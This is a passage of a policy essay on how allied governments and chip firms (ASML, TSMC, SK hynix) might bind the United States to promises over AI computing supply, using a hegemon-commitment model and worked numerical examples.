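Washington would have little to fear from this default if it expected AGI within a year. The Netherlands could improve the deal by asking for a tenth of all new computing and by persuading South Korea to suspend memory deliveries after a breach. The suspension would affect data centres in six to nine months. Both terms would need to be in the original agreement, since South Korea would have little reason to join a losing dispute later.

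### Why Washington might bind itself

Clayton and colleagues give a reason for a powerful country to limit its own coercion. In the simplest version of their model, foreign firms can use that country's financial services or an alternative in their own countries, and each service improves as more firms use it.

Suppose a partner country's firms would earn 100 using American services and 60 using a well-developed home alternative. If they came to rely on American services, the neglected alternative would be worth only 50. If nothing restrained the United States, it could then threaten to cut them off and demand 50, leaving them with 50. The partner's government would foresee this and keep its firms on the home alternative, where they would earn 60, and the United States would get nothing.

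If the United States commits to taking only 10, the firms use American services and keep 90, so both sides gain. Clayton and colleagues prove that a hegemon is better off committing to take a small enough share than making no commitment. They suggest this helps explain why powerful countries set up international organisations whose rules constrain them.

For AI, the alternatives might include an allied frontier project or a lithography machine without American parts. Washington could discourage both by making its promises harder to break. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that the complete separation in the simple model is an extreme result. They also assume that the hegemon can commit itself, which is the difficult part here. Hosted chips and staged deliveries could make that commitment more believable.

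#### If AGI brings a lasting advantage

The United States benefits from keeping its promises because its partners will then cooperate later, so this benefit may vanish if it expects to stop needing them. Suppose allied cooperation is worth 10 units a year to Washington, and breaking its promises would bring a one-time gain of 40. Over 20 years, cooperation is worth 200, so Washington keeps its word. If AGI will make the allies unnecessary in two years, cooperation is worth only 20, and Washington gains by breaking its promises.

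This objection is serious because the promise would be weakest when the allies most wanted to use it. But running AGI for a whole economy would take enormous numbers of chips, and even if an AI could design a memory factory, building it would take time. American leaders also may not know when AGI will arrive or how long their lead will last. That uncertainty gives them a reason to accept limits early, and gives allies a reason to get chips onto their own soil before it ends.

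### What the companies would accept

A Dutch prime minister can promise to grant or refuse export licences, but the promise in the worked example also requires ASML to abandon some of its best customers. According to Shilov (2026), ASML has sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026, so all its new business is with buyers outside the Dutch government's jurisdiction. Those buyers would be nervous about buying machines that the government might stop ASML from maintaining.

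ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act's restrictions on sales to China would speed up Chinese work on competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). A Dutch threat to TSMC or Intel could speed up similar work in the United States. ASML would welcome guaranteed orders or prepayment, but the right to withdraw its engineers would benefit the Dutch government rather than the company.

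| Company | Terms it might accept | Terms it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Long-term orders, payment for extra capacity | A government right to withdraw engineers |
| TSMC | Prepaid capacity, a data centre in Taiwan | Refusing to package an American customer's chips |
| SK hynix | A share of accelerators reserved for South Korea at the normal price | Breaking supply contracts or risking its American equipment licences |

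SK hynix could accept a reserved share because it would still sell all its memory, and TSMC could accept a Taiwanese data centre for a similar reason. Both would lobby hard against a clause that made them stop deliveries, and their lawyers would ask who would pay the damages.

A government could answer them by requiring the clause in every new supply contract, so that a suspension after an American breach would not break the contract. It would also have to promise compensation, which in the Dutch example would cost about €21 billion in the first year to cover ASML's lost sales. A government unwilling to set that money aside would do better to ask for hosted chips, which it could keep without stopping its companies' sales.
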